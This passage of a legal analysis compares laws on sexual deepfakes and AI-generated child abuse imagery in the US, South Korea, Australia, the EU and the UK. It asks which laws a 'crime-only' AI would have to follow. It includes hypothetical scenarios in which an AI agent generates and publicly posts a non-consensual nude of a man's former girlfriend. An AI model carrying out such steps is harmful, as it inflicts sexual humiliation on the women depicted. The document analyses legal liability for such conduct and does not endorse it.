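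The exceptions cover police and intelligence work, and good-faith disclosures for legal proceedings, medicine, science, education or reporting unlawful content. They also cover disclosures reasonably intended to help the person shown, and people who publish images of themselves. When someone is convicted of publishing, the court must order them to compensate the victim and to forfeit the images, any proceeds and the property used to commit the crime.

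The threat offences apply to anyone who threatens to publish in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The shorter maximum sentence for threats involving forgeries is hard to justify. By definition, the victim's employer or family could not tell the forgery from a real photograph, so the blackmailer has much the same power over her.

### An agent that generates and posts

The text of the Act criminalises publication but not creation, though Miers writes that it covers both. It also contains no offence of requesting or possessing a forgery of an adult.

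Suppose a man in Ohio gives an AI agent a clothed photograph of his former girlfriend. He tells it to make a realistic nude and post it on a public forum to humiliate her. The agent would work through these steps:

1. It accepts the instruction.
2. It generates the picture and saves it.
3. It opens a forum account and attaches the picture to a draft.
4. It publishes the post.

The man first commits an offence under the Act at step 4. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, and Congress did not add one to the Act, so he is not guilty under it if the agent stops at step 3. Once the post is public, it is no defence that the agent published it, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself.

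Federal law can apply before he posts the picture if he does more than make it. If he messages her after step 2 threatening to post it, the threat is a crime even if he never does. If he planned the scheme with a friend, general conspiracy law could apply as soon as either man took a step towards carrying it out, and making the picture could be that step.

A crime-only agent should still refuse at step 1, because the man has told it about the crime. If he had asked only for the picture, it would have no reason under federal law to refuse.

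Even step 4 is less certain than it looks, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide that sending a picture to one person by email or direct message is not publishing it, since the word ordinarily means making something known to the public. At least one federal court has read the term more broadly under a different part of the same statute. If the word is ambiguous, courts may interpret it in the defendant's favour.

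The harm element can also make it unclear, at the moment of posting, whether the post is an offence. If the man posts the picture to impress strangers, with no wish to hurt her, he commits the offence only if it goes on to harm her, and an agent would have to predict whether it will.

The agent's developer could also face questions about criminal liability. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from much liability for their users' content, does not bar federal criminal charges. The Act's defence for companies that merely provide access or a connection does not cover creating the content, so it would be a poor fit for a company whose model made the picture. The developer's better argument is that nobody at the company knowingly published anything.

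### Removal within 48 hours

The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, or that regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. It excludes email and broadband providers, and most sites where the provider chooses most of the content, such as a newspaper site with a comments section.

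The person shown, or someone acting for her, must send the platform a signed written request that identifies the image, states her good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. She doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, so the platform may have to remove an image even if publishing it was not a criminal offence under the Act.

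There is some doubt about whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The Act's criminal provisions distinguish between "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only the first. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments both ways. The stronger argument is that deepfakes are covered, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

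Miers thinks generative AI tools probably fall within the duty. That seems right for a service with a public gallery, but doubtful for one that shows an image only to the user who requested it, because the duty concerns images published on a platform. Ofcom found a similar gap for the standalone Grok app.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforces the duty. Shortly before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them.

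The FTC then warned 12 "nudify" websites to comply immediately, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The template for the warning letters gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation, but states that the FTC had not formally determined that the recipient broke the law. On 23 September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

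The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. If it sues one, the platform may argue that Section 230 still protects it, because Congress did not say how the two laws interact. The FTC could answer that the newer duty would have little effect if the older immunity overrode it.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed his victims with calls, voicemails, text messages and web posts, using both real and AI-generated images. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* says he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone.

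On 8 September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that he created more than 700 images and posted them to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone.

According to the local broadcaster WHIO, the US Attorney, Dominick Gerace, credited the new law with showing that offenders will not get away with "producing and posting" such content. That gives the Act too much credit, because it does not punish production and its longest prison term for any one offence is three years. The other two crimes probably account for most of Strahler's sentence. But the Act did fill a gap, since Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes, according to Cole.

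In June 2026, federal authorities also used the Act to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the domains of a website that was publishing hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic images and videos of women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* says the victims included heads of state, athletes, journalists and entertainers. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site. The Americans shared evidence with French investigators, who arrested someone in Nice on French charges.

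Neither case shows much about how courts will interpret the Act. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what "publish" or "public concern" means. The judge who issued the seizure warrant needed only probable cause to believe that people were using the domains to break the law.

### What critics say

Miers accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She mainly objects that the removal duty encourages platforms to take down lawful images, because they risk a penalty for leaving an image up but are immune from claims if they remove it in good faith. The duty also has no exception for satire or matters of public concern. She notes that Trump told Congress he would use the law himself, saying nobody gets treated worse online than he does.

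The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defends the Act by arguing that AI now makes anyone a potential target and that families need a way to respond. Speed matters to that defence because copies can spread while a platform deliberates. The immunity is also narrower than Miers suggests, because it applies only when unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts. Still, a cautious company will probably remove a borderline picture rather than debate it. An exception for satire would have taken little protection away from genuine victims.

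False requests are a related problem. Miers points out that complainants don't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and the Act gives uploaders no chance to object. In the US copyright system, uploaders can contest a removal, and people who knowingly make false claims can be liable for damages. The reply is that the Act requires a signature and contact details, and that a more demanding process would discourage frightened victims. How much protection the signature gives depends on what counts as a "valid" request. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* explains that one reading requires removal once the paperwork is complete, while another lets the platform consider whether the claim is true. The second reading would stop more false requests, but platforms would have only 48 hours to investigate whether the person consented.

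The offences involving minors raise a constitutional question. Federal child pornography law requires sexually explicit conduct, which courts have defined narrowly, but the Act's offences can cover simple nudity if the publisher had a bad motive. Miers gives the example of a family bathtub photograph with a mocking caption, which a prosecutor might call an attempt to humiliate the child. She also thinks words such as "harass" and "humiliate" are too vague.

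Defenders can point to the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont), which have upheld laws against non-consensual intimate images, mostly under the strictest First Amendment test. The Congressional Research Service notes that those laws, like the federal Act, have demanding mental-state requirements, and a prosecutor would have to prove the parent's intention beyond reasonable doubt. But it also notes that the state laws have exceptions for matters of public concern and for adults with no reasonable expectation of privacy. The federal offences involving minors have neither exception, so the state rulings support them less than they support the offences involving adults.

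Sex workers may get less protection than other adults. The Act covers an image only if the person had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. Miers warns that a court could take this phrase to mean the body parts shown, in which case a performer who has sold nude photographs might have no protection against any later nude image. Congress more likely wanted to exclude lawful pornography that performers had agreed to sell. On a narrower reading, a forgery depicts an invented scene, which the performer never exposed. This reading is more sensible, but the wording is loose enough for a defence lawyer to argue for the broader one.

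### Texas, Florida and Ohio

The federal Act leaves other relevant laws in place. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* describes a "patchwork" of criminal deepfake rules in almost every state. Some of those rules apply before anyone publishes anything.

Section 21.165 of the Texas Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly produce or electronically distribute a sexually explicit deepfake without the effective consent of the person it appears to show. A prosecutor can therefore charge someone who made a deepfake but never shared it. The section originally covered only video, but the legislature extended it to still images from September 2025. The offence is normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail.

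Florida first criminalised promoting altered sexual images. Since October 2025, section 836.13 of the Florida Statutes has also made it a crime to wilfully generate such an image of an identifiable person without consent. The offence is a third-degree felony punishable by up to five years in prison, far more than the English creation offence allows and more than the federal Act allows for publication.

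Suppose three men each ask an image model for a realistic nude of an adult colleague and keep the result on their phones. The man in Houston has probably committed a misdemeanour and the man in Miami a felony. The man in Columbus has committed no offence under the federal Act, and Ohio has no deepfake law. All three would commit the same federal crime if they later posted the pictures to humiliate the women.

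A company that applied X's January rule here would have to determine which state each user is in, such as Ohio or Florida. An internet address identifies a user's state less reliably than their country, and a user can cross a state line during a conversation. Courts may also strike down some state laws. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees with xAI that Minnesota's ban is unconstitutional.

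As with Belfast and Leeds, a developer could avoid all this by adopting one policy for the whole country.

### The DEFIANCE Act

Congress has considered addressing the creation of deepfakes through civil lawsuits. The DEFIANCE Act would let the person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, or held it intending to share it, without her consent. She could also sue someone who requested and received it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the defendant must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility.

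She could claim damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Or she could recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue after discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. Labelling the image as fake would not protect the defendant against her claim. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not mention labels, so a defendant who marked a fake "AI-generated" might argue that a reasonable person could tell it from a real photograph.

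Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, courts must order restitution after a conviction for publishing, but a prosecutor must first bring a case and win it. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Stall AOC's Paris Hilton-Backed Bill* therefore goes too far in claiming that the Act gave victims no route to compensation. A 2022 federal law already lets victims of non-consensual intimate images sue, although it does not explicitly mention deepfakes and courts have not settled whether it covers them.

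The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on 13 January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024. The House of Representatives had not voted on it by 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to campaign for it. Hilton says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson's office did not respond when asked why the bill had stalled. IBTimes UK repeats a Politico report in which unnamed people working on the bill claimed that Republican leaders did not want to give its Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a victory. The leaders have not confirmed this, and Johnson has publicly supported the bill.

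The bill lapses if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters must then start again in both chambers. If a man in Ohio makes a private deepfake of a colleague, the bill would let her sue him, but making it would still not be a federal crime. The bill would therefore give an AI a new reason to refuse him only if the AI follows civil law as well as criminal law.

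## South Korea, Australia and the European Union

Unlike the English offences and US federal law, South Korean law punishes people who knowingly watch an intimate deepfake. Australia has a federal offence of sending such images and state offences of making them. The European Union requires member states to criminalise some sharing of these images and has banned some of the AI systems that produce them.

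### South Korea

Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that tens of thousands of women in South Korea had been targets of digital sex crimes. One woman said somebody had attached her face to a stranger's naked body. The law at the time punished people who made sexual deepfake videos to distribute them, but not people who watched them. In *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*, Jo and Jang describe a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another person's body and spread the videos on Instagram. Police arrested him, but the people who watched the videos had committed no offence.

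In August 2024 Korean media exposed Telegram groups whose members swapped sexual deepfakes of women they knew, many of them students. The outcry led to new legislation within weeks. Asia Economy's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* sets out the amendment that a parliamentary committee approved on 25 September. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute the video, which was as hard as proving a motive under the early English drafts. The maximum sentence for making a sexual deepfake is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, in line with the penalties for illegal filming. Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won.

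The Cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo says in Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* that many offenders are teenagers who don't realise they are committing a serious crime. If he is right, a longer maximum sentence may not do much to deter teenagers who don't know about it. A model that refuses and explains the law could do more good, because they would learn about the law before breaking it.

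The viewing offence matters most for AI agents that search the web. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and download a sexual deepfake that somebody else made of an actress. The English offences cover making, requesting and sharing, so the user would not commit any of them by saving a copy for himself. In South Korea, downloading it is a crime, so a law-following agent has to refuse even though it would not be generating anything.

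Legislators added the word "knowingly" to this offence because they worried about people who store or view the material without realising what it is. The word also protects a user whose agent collects everything it can find about the actress and picks up a deepfake by accident. He should delete the file once he knows what it is.

Bailie calls the Korean law one of the most comprehensive, but the heading of the relevant article is much narrower than its content. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list translates it as "Distribution of False Video Products", so an AI that read only the headings could wrongly conclude that creating sexual deepfakes in private was legal.

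### Australia

Australian states make most of the country's criminal law. The federal parliament has power over telecommunications, so it based its deepfake offence on the use of a "carriage service", such as a phone network or the internet.

| Law | Acts covered | Maximum prison term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | Making, sharing, threatening to share | 3 years | 30 July 2023 |
| Federal | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender made the image | 3 September 2024 |
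| South Australia | Making, sharing, threatening to share | 2 years for making, or 4 if the image purports to show a real person under 17 | 3 November 2025 |
| New South Wales | Making, sharing, threatening to do either | 3 years for making | 16 February 2026 |

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* makes it an offence to transmit sexual material of another adult while knowing that the person does not consent, or being reckless about it. A sender who never considers consent counts as reckless. The offence covers both real photographs and deepfakes. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 81* (2024), the equivalent earlier offence applied only if the sender had used a phone or internet service in a menacing, harassing or offensive way. Australia, like England, has moved towards a test based on consent.

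The longer maximum applies if the sender "was responsible for the creation or alteration of the material". This wording suits prompting a model better than the word "create" in English law, because a person can be responsible for a picture that software drew. But making the picture is not a federal offence if the person never sends it.

The Act defines transmitting to include making material available, and a company that hosts an image model sends each picture to its user over the internet. Read literally, this definition could cover what the company does, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company had the required state of mind. Generating a picture with a model on the user's own laptop involves no transmission, so the federal offence could give a hosted model a reason to refuse that a downloaded one lacks, even though Parliament did not set out to punish creation.

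Senders have several defences, including one for material that a reasonable person would find acceptable in the circumstances. The court has to consider the content, the vulnerability of the person shown, the effect on her privacy and her relationship with the sender. This defence can cover satire, but an AI would have little basis for judging whether it applies, since it would usually know only the content.

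Victoria criminalised the creation of sexual deepfakes two and a half years before England did. Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *What is 'Revenge Porn'?* dates the current offences to 30 July 2023, and Victoria Police's *Image based sexual offences* says that "producing" an intimate image includes creating it digitally. According to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), production is an offence only if it also goes against community standards of acceptable conduct. Its example is putting another person's face onto a photograph of a naked person.

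### Images of simulated people

A model can produce a realistic nude of a particular woman without copying any part of a photograph of her, which raises the question of whether the result counts as an image of her. The minister Kyam Maher told South Australia's upper house that existing offences covered the distribution of edited images, but that it was unclear whether they covered images wholly generated by AI (Parliament of South Australia, *Legislative Council*, 2024).

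South Australia and New South Wales both solved this by defining a "simulated person", someone in a generated image whom the law links to a real individual. The link can be a claim or a resemblance, but the two states describe it differently.

South Australia's *Summary Offences (Humiliating, Degrading or Invasive Depictions) Amendment Act 2025* requires the image to purport to depict a particular real person, or to resemble her so closely that a reasonable person who knew her would think it likely to depict her. New South Wales' *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* requires the image to purport expressly to be a genuine depiction of a person, or to resemble her closely enough that a reasonable person who knew her would consider it genuine.

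Suppose a man generates a nude of a colleague and adds a caption with her name and the words "made with AI". In South Australia, the caption probably helps to convict him because it identifies her. In New South Wales, he could argue that the picture does not purport to be genuine and that nobody who read the caption would think it was. A court there might well judge the picture without the caption, but the South Australian wording leaves no room for the argument.

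New South Wales also makes it an offence to alter an image of a real person so that it becomes intimate, and this part of the section does not use the "simulated person" test. A man who uploads his colleague's photograph and has an AI model undress her can therefore be convicted whether or not the image has a caption. In both cases, the prosecutor must prove that he knew she did not consent or was reckless about it.

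The same man might not be guilty of the creation offence in South Australia. The state's new offences exclude content that "consists of or incorporates" an image already covered by the older provisions, and an edited photograph may fall within that exclusion. Maher described the older provisions as a ban on distributing edited images. If they do not also ban making such images, a man in Adelaide commits an offence by generating a nude from scratch but not by editing a photograph and keeping the result. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this, since the edited picture may be the more convincing of the two, and a court might avoid it by reading "incorporates" narrowly.

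Unlike the others, the South Australian Act also covers humiliating or degrading images that are not sexual, so it could apply to a realistic fake of a colleague being beaten up. Its artistic-merit exception applies to distributing an image but not to creating one, so an artist could in theory be guilty of creating a work that she was free to exhibit.

Consent also works differently there, since the accused has to prove that the person shown agreed in writing, rather than the prosecutor having to prove that consent was missing.

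South Australia's law commenced 165 days after enactment and New South Wales' 146 days after, compared with 232 days in England. New South Wales' *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) gave the public 80 days' notice of the start date, compared with 22 in England. The federal Act commenced the day after Royal Assent. A developer with users across Australia that followed only the law in force would have had to deal with all three commencement dates in about 18 months.

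### The European directive and the Czech offence

In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive on violence against women and domestic violence. According to Bailie, member states have until June 2027 to meet its minimum criminal-law standards on sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent and on threatening to share them. Because a directive binds only governments, an AI that follows criminal law has to look up the national law of each member state.

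The laws of EU member states differ considerably. In the Netherlands, making or possessing a sexual image of someone without their knowledge or consent carries up to a year in prison, and distributing it carries up to two. In Ireland, distributing or publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, or threatening to do so, carries up to seven years if the accused intends to cause harm or is reckless about causing it. Denmark has been preparing to use copyright rules to give people more control over AI imitations of their face and voice.

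The Czech Republic went further than the directive requires, 17 months before the deadline. Since 1 January 2026 it has been a crime there to misuse someone's identity to produce pornography. Refresher, a Czech online magazine, quotes the statute, which covers anyone who makes, offers, sells or otherwise supplies a pornographic work that depicts or uses a person they know has not consented. Making the work is an offence even if it is never shared, whatever the maker's motive. The basic maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to three if the offender publishes the work on an open website, and to five in the most serious cases, such as those involving a cross-border organised group.

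The word "know" makes the Czech offence narrower than the English one. A man who honestly but unreasonably believes that his colleague would not mind has a defence under Czech law, but English law would require reasonable grounds for his belief. The word "pornographic" may also exclude some plain nudes that English law covers. The Czech offence can, however, apply to erotic audio that imitates someone's voice, which the English offence does not cover because it is limited to images.

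### The AI Act's ban on certain systems

The second European measure, a ban on nudification tools, regulates products. The European Commission did not include it in its November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Grok scandal broke after that proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament backed an equivalent one at the same time. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

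European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits selling, launching or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without her "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. On its own, this would ban almost every capable image model, because most of them could produce such a picture under some conditions. The amendment therefore limits the ban on suppliers to two situations:

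- producing this material is the system's intended purpose
- producing it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it

The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and ways to report misuse. A supplier's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that offers a system for making sexual images of real people must provide a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

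Unlike the English offence, which leaves the question open, the ban specifies that editing a photograph does not count as manipulation if the edit neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Turning a picture of a woman in underwear into a nude clearly exposes more of her, so this exception does not cover it. But the ban does not apply to realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay covered and nothing sexually explicit happens, so it would not cover most of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January 2026.

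Article 99 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a maximum fine for prohibited practices of €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules against companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, and against AI built into very large platforms. Grok on X seems to fall into both categories. The Office can also order a company to correct the problem and impose daily penalties until it does. A company might try to rely on a clause of the amendment that places breaches of "any applicable provision" in a lower band of fines, but the specific maximum for prohibited practices probably prevails.

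These sanctions are regulatory rather than criminal, because a supervisor imposes them on a business without a criminal trial and they cannot put anyone in prison. According to the preamble, criminal law is separate, and prosecutors may still charge the same conduct. However, the preamble also states that some penalties under the AI Act could be criminal in nature, in which case member states must avoid punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

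The ban also leaves out the typical offender. It applies to "deployers" who use a system to make this material, and the AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man in Prague who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph is breaking the criminal law, but the AI Act does not cover him.

The December ban therefore gives a crime-only system no reason to refuse. It may still be the most effective of these European laws at making models refuse, because it gives every company that sells an image model in the EU a strong financial reason to train the model to do so.

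### Sydney, Seoul and a server in Ireland

Suppose a man in Sydney uses an image model that runs on a server in Ireland. He is interested in a woman who is a Korean citizen, lives in Seoul and has not given any consent. He might ask the system to make a nude image from her photograph for him to keep, download a sexual deepfake of her that someone else made, or post one publicly to humiliate her.

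| Request | New South Wales (user) | South Korea (person shown) | Ireland (server) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one and keep it | Crime | Crime | Not covered by the distribution offence |
| Download and watch one | Not covered by the creation or sharing offences | Crime | Not covered by the distribution offence |
| Post one to humiliate her | Crime | Crime | Crime |

The server's location is the worst guide to which country's law to follow. The man has probably never thought about where the server is, and if its location decided the matter, the company could change the answer to his first request by moving its computers. The Irish server does not by itself bring the request under the AI Act, because that depends mainly on whether the company supplies the system in the EU.

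If the AI follows the law where the user is, it refuses to make or post the image but may download one. This rule has a lot in its favour, because criminal law usually applies to what people do within a country's borders, the man can be expected to know his own state's law, and the system can usually tell which country he is in, which X's January rule relied on. But the woman's protection then depends on where her harasser lives. If he moved to Dublin, criminal law would give the AI no reason to refuse to make the picture.

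If the AI followed the strictest law of any country connected with a request, it would refuse all three requests. But it would have to know that the woman lives in Seoul, which a photograph rarely shows. The rule would also extend bad laws to users in other countries. A user in Sydney could not get help with an essay mocking a foreign king if the king's country jailed people for mocking him.

Restricting the rule to the strictest *applicable* law avoids that problem, but the AI must then work out whose law applies, which is harder. South Korean law can cover a crime that a foreigner commits against a Korean abroad, but generally only if the act is also a crime where he committed it. Making the picture in Sydney meets that condition, but watching one there seems not to. The AI would end up giving the same three answers as it would under the law of New South Wales.

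The common core is what all the connected countries forbid, which here means posting the image, at least when the man wants to hurt her. The AI can apply this rule without knowing where anyone is, and no country can complain that a foreign legislature has imposed its views. The rule will also become more secure as EU states meet the June 2027 deadline. But it is a low standard, because Ireland's offence and US federal law both do not cover private creation. A system that followed only the common core would therefore make the image for him.

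The most workable rule for a crime-only system seems to be to follow the law of the user's location and apply the common core as a minimum everywhere. The minimum would cover users who hide their location or live somewhere with no law on the subject. It would not stop the man in Dublin who wants a private picture, but if his image model is on sale in the EU, it ought to refuse him anyway, because the AI Act requires its supplier to have adequate safeguards against making such pictures.

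## AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Realistic computer-made sexual images of children were illegal in the United Kingdom long before image generators existed. Parliament therefore did not need a new offence for creating them, though it did for intimate deepfakes of adults, and its recent laws fill gaps left by the existing ban. Banning these images has been harder in the United States because the Constitution protects some of them when no real child appears in them.

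### Pseudo-photographs and prohibited images

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered indecent photographs of children. In 1994 Parliament extended it to pseudo-photographs. The definition, quoted in the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers any image that "appears to be a photograph", however it was made. The factsheet confirms that this includes AI images.

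As with intimate deepfakes, whether an image shows a child or an adult depends on the predominant impression it gives, and the child doesn't have to be real. Making or distributing child sexual abuse material carries up to ten years in prison and possessing it up to five, compared with six months for creating an intimate deepfake of an adult.

Cartoons, drawings and obvious computer graphics fall under a separate, narrower offence of possessing a "prohibited image of a child", in section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The image must be pornographic and obscene, and must show certain sexual acts or focus on the child's genitals or anal region. The maximum sentence is three years. A legal overview on Mondaq describes creating these images as illegal too. Section 62 covers only possession, but anyone who makes such an image on their own computer will normally possess it. A user who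 asks for a drawing instead of a photograph faces a lower maximum sentence but usually still commits a crime.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence for tools that generate these images and amends a 2015 ban on possessing guidance about sexually abusing children. That ban left out pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover a written guide to making abuse images with AI. The amendment covers such guides, but the government's legislation website still marked it as not in force in August 2026. Once it is in force, it could be illegal for a user to keep a chatbot's answer that gives such guidance.

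Another part of the Act took effect on 6 November and bans possessing or publishing pornography that shows sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that this includes AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026) quotes an exception for cases where it is "fanciful" that the person is under 16. This exception probably covers a middle-aged man in a school uniform but may not cover a 19-year-old in the same uniform.

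### Ashcroft and the obscenity statute

American law on child sexual abuse material was originally based on the harm to the children who appear in it. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of sexual images of real children even if the images were not legally obscene, because producing them involved abuse and circulating them prolonged the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) also let states ban possession at home.

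In 1996 Congress went further and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It held that the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply to images made without a real child, and that the ban was not limited to obscene material. It also rejected the government's other arguments, according to a later judgment in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026).

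| Government's argument | Supreme Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use the images to groom children | The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because children might see it |
| The images could encourage abusers to act | The link to actual abuse was too remote |
| A ban would shrink the market for images of real children | If the two were interchangeable, the legal images would drive out the illegal ones |
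| Prosecutors may be unable to tell which images show real children | The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The Court did not rule on a separate provision covering innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, but it noted that such images affect those children's interests. A sexual AI edit of a classmate's photograph therefore has a much weaker claim to constitutional protection than a picture of an invented child.

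Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene depictions of any kind, including drawings, and applies even if the child depicted does not exist. Courts treat a work as obscene if it meets all three parts of a 1973 test: the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

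Prosecutors have already used this law against AI images, including those that James Strahler made in Ohio.

### The Anderegg ruling

Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and with sending some to a minor. They accept that none of the images depicts an actual child or can be linked to one. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the others, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the judge's decision on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

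The judges relied mainly on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines and because *Stanley* concerned only images of adults. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the decision had depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

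The government could still have won by showing a reason strong enough to override that privacy, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. But it made essentially the arguments in the table, and the judges had to follow the Supreme Court's answers to them. *Ashcroft* still allowed the government to prove a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse. The government produced no new evidence of one, and the judges' own brief look at the research was inconclusive.

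The judges had misgivings about this result, and two of the three, Lee and Kolar, wrote separately that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. The argument about telling real images from fake ones has become much stronger since 2002, as Justices O'Connor and Thomas predicted at the time. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, from the child-protection group PACT, makes a different argument, that image models learn from existing pictures. That could connect an invented child to real ones, but the connection is weak if the training data contained no abuse images.

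The possession charge could still be reinstated. The government had 90 days, until 23 November, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless it obtained more time or sought a rehearing first. It does not appear to have asked. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor, and the appeal did not decide whether he is guilty of any of them.

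### When a crime depends on a pending judgment

Possessing an obscene, realistic AI image of an invented child is a crime in both England and France, even if the image is kept privately at home. French law bans such images whether or not a real person appears in them, according to Clubic's *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles*.

In Milwaukee, section 1466A still makes possession a crime, but prosecutors cannot use it against a man whose case resembles Anderegg's. That ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, which upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* and had earlier refused to strike down the possession provision as a whole. Neither decision settles whether someone may keep such an image at home, so a man in Minnesota has much less protection.

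If the Supreme Court took the case and reversed the ruling, keeping the file in Milwaukee would become punishable again without any change to the statute. An AI that reads only the statute would miss the current exception, and one that learned about the exception from a news report might not know if it had since been reversed.

The ruling covers only possession, which limits its relevance to image models. A hosted model also has to send the image to the user, and *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material across state lines. An agent asked to copy the man's files to a cloud service has the same problem. The harder case is a model that runs on his own laptop, where making an image and possessing it are almost the same act. Anderegg argued that he had a right to "possess and produce" obscene material at home, as The Independent reported, but the production charge survived. A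 later court will have to explain why the right to possess such an image at home does not include a right to make it.

*Stanley*, like Article 7 of the European Convention, limits only the state, so a model may still refuse to sort the man's collection.

### How many images there are

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed, publishes the best-known counts of this material. Its analysts assess material under UK law. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, they class an AI image as realistic if they cannot distinguish it from a real photograph. They count non-photographic images separately.

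| Realistic AI material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |

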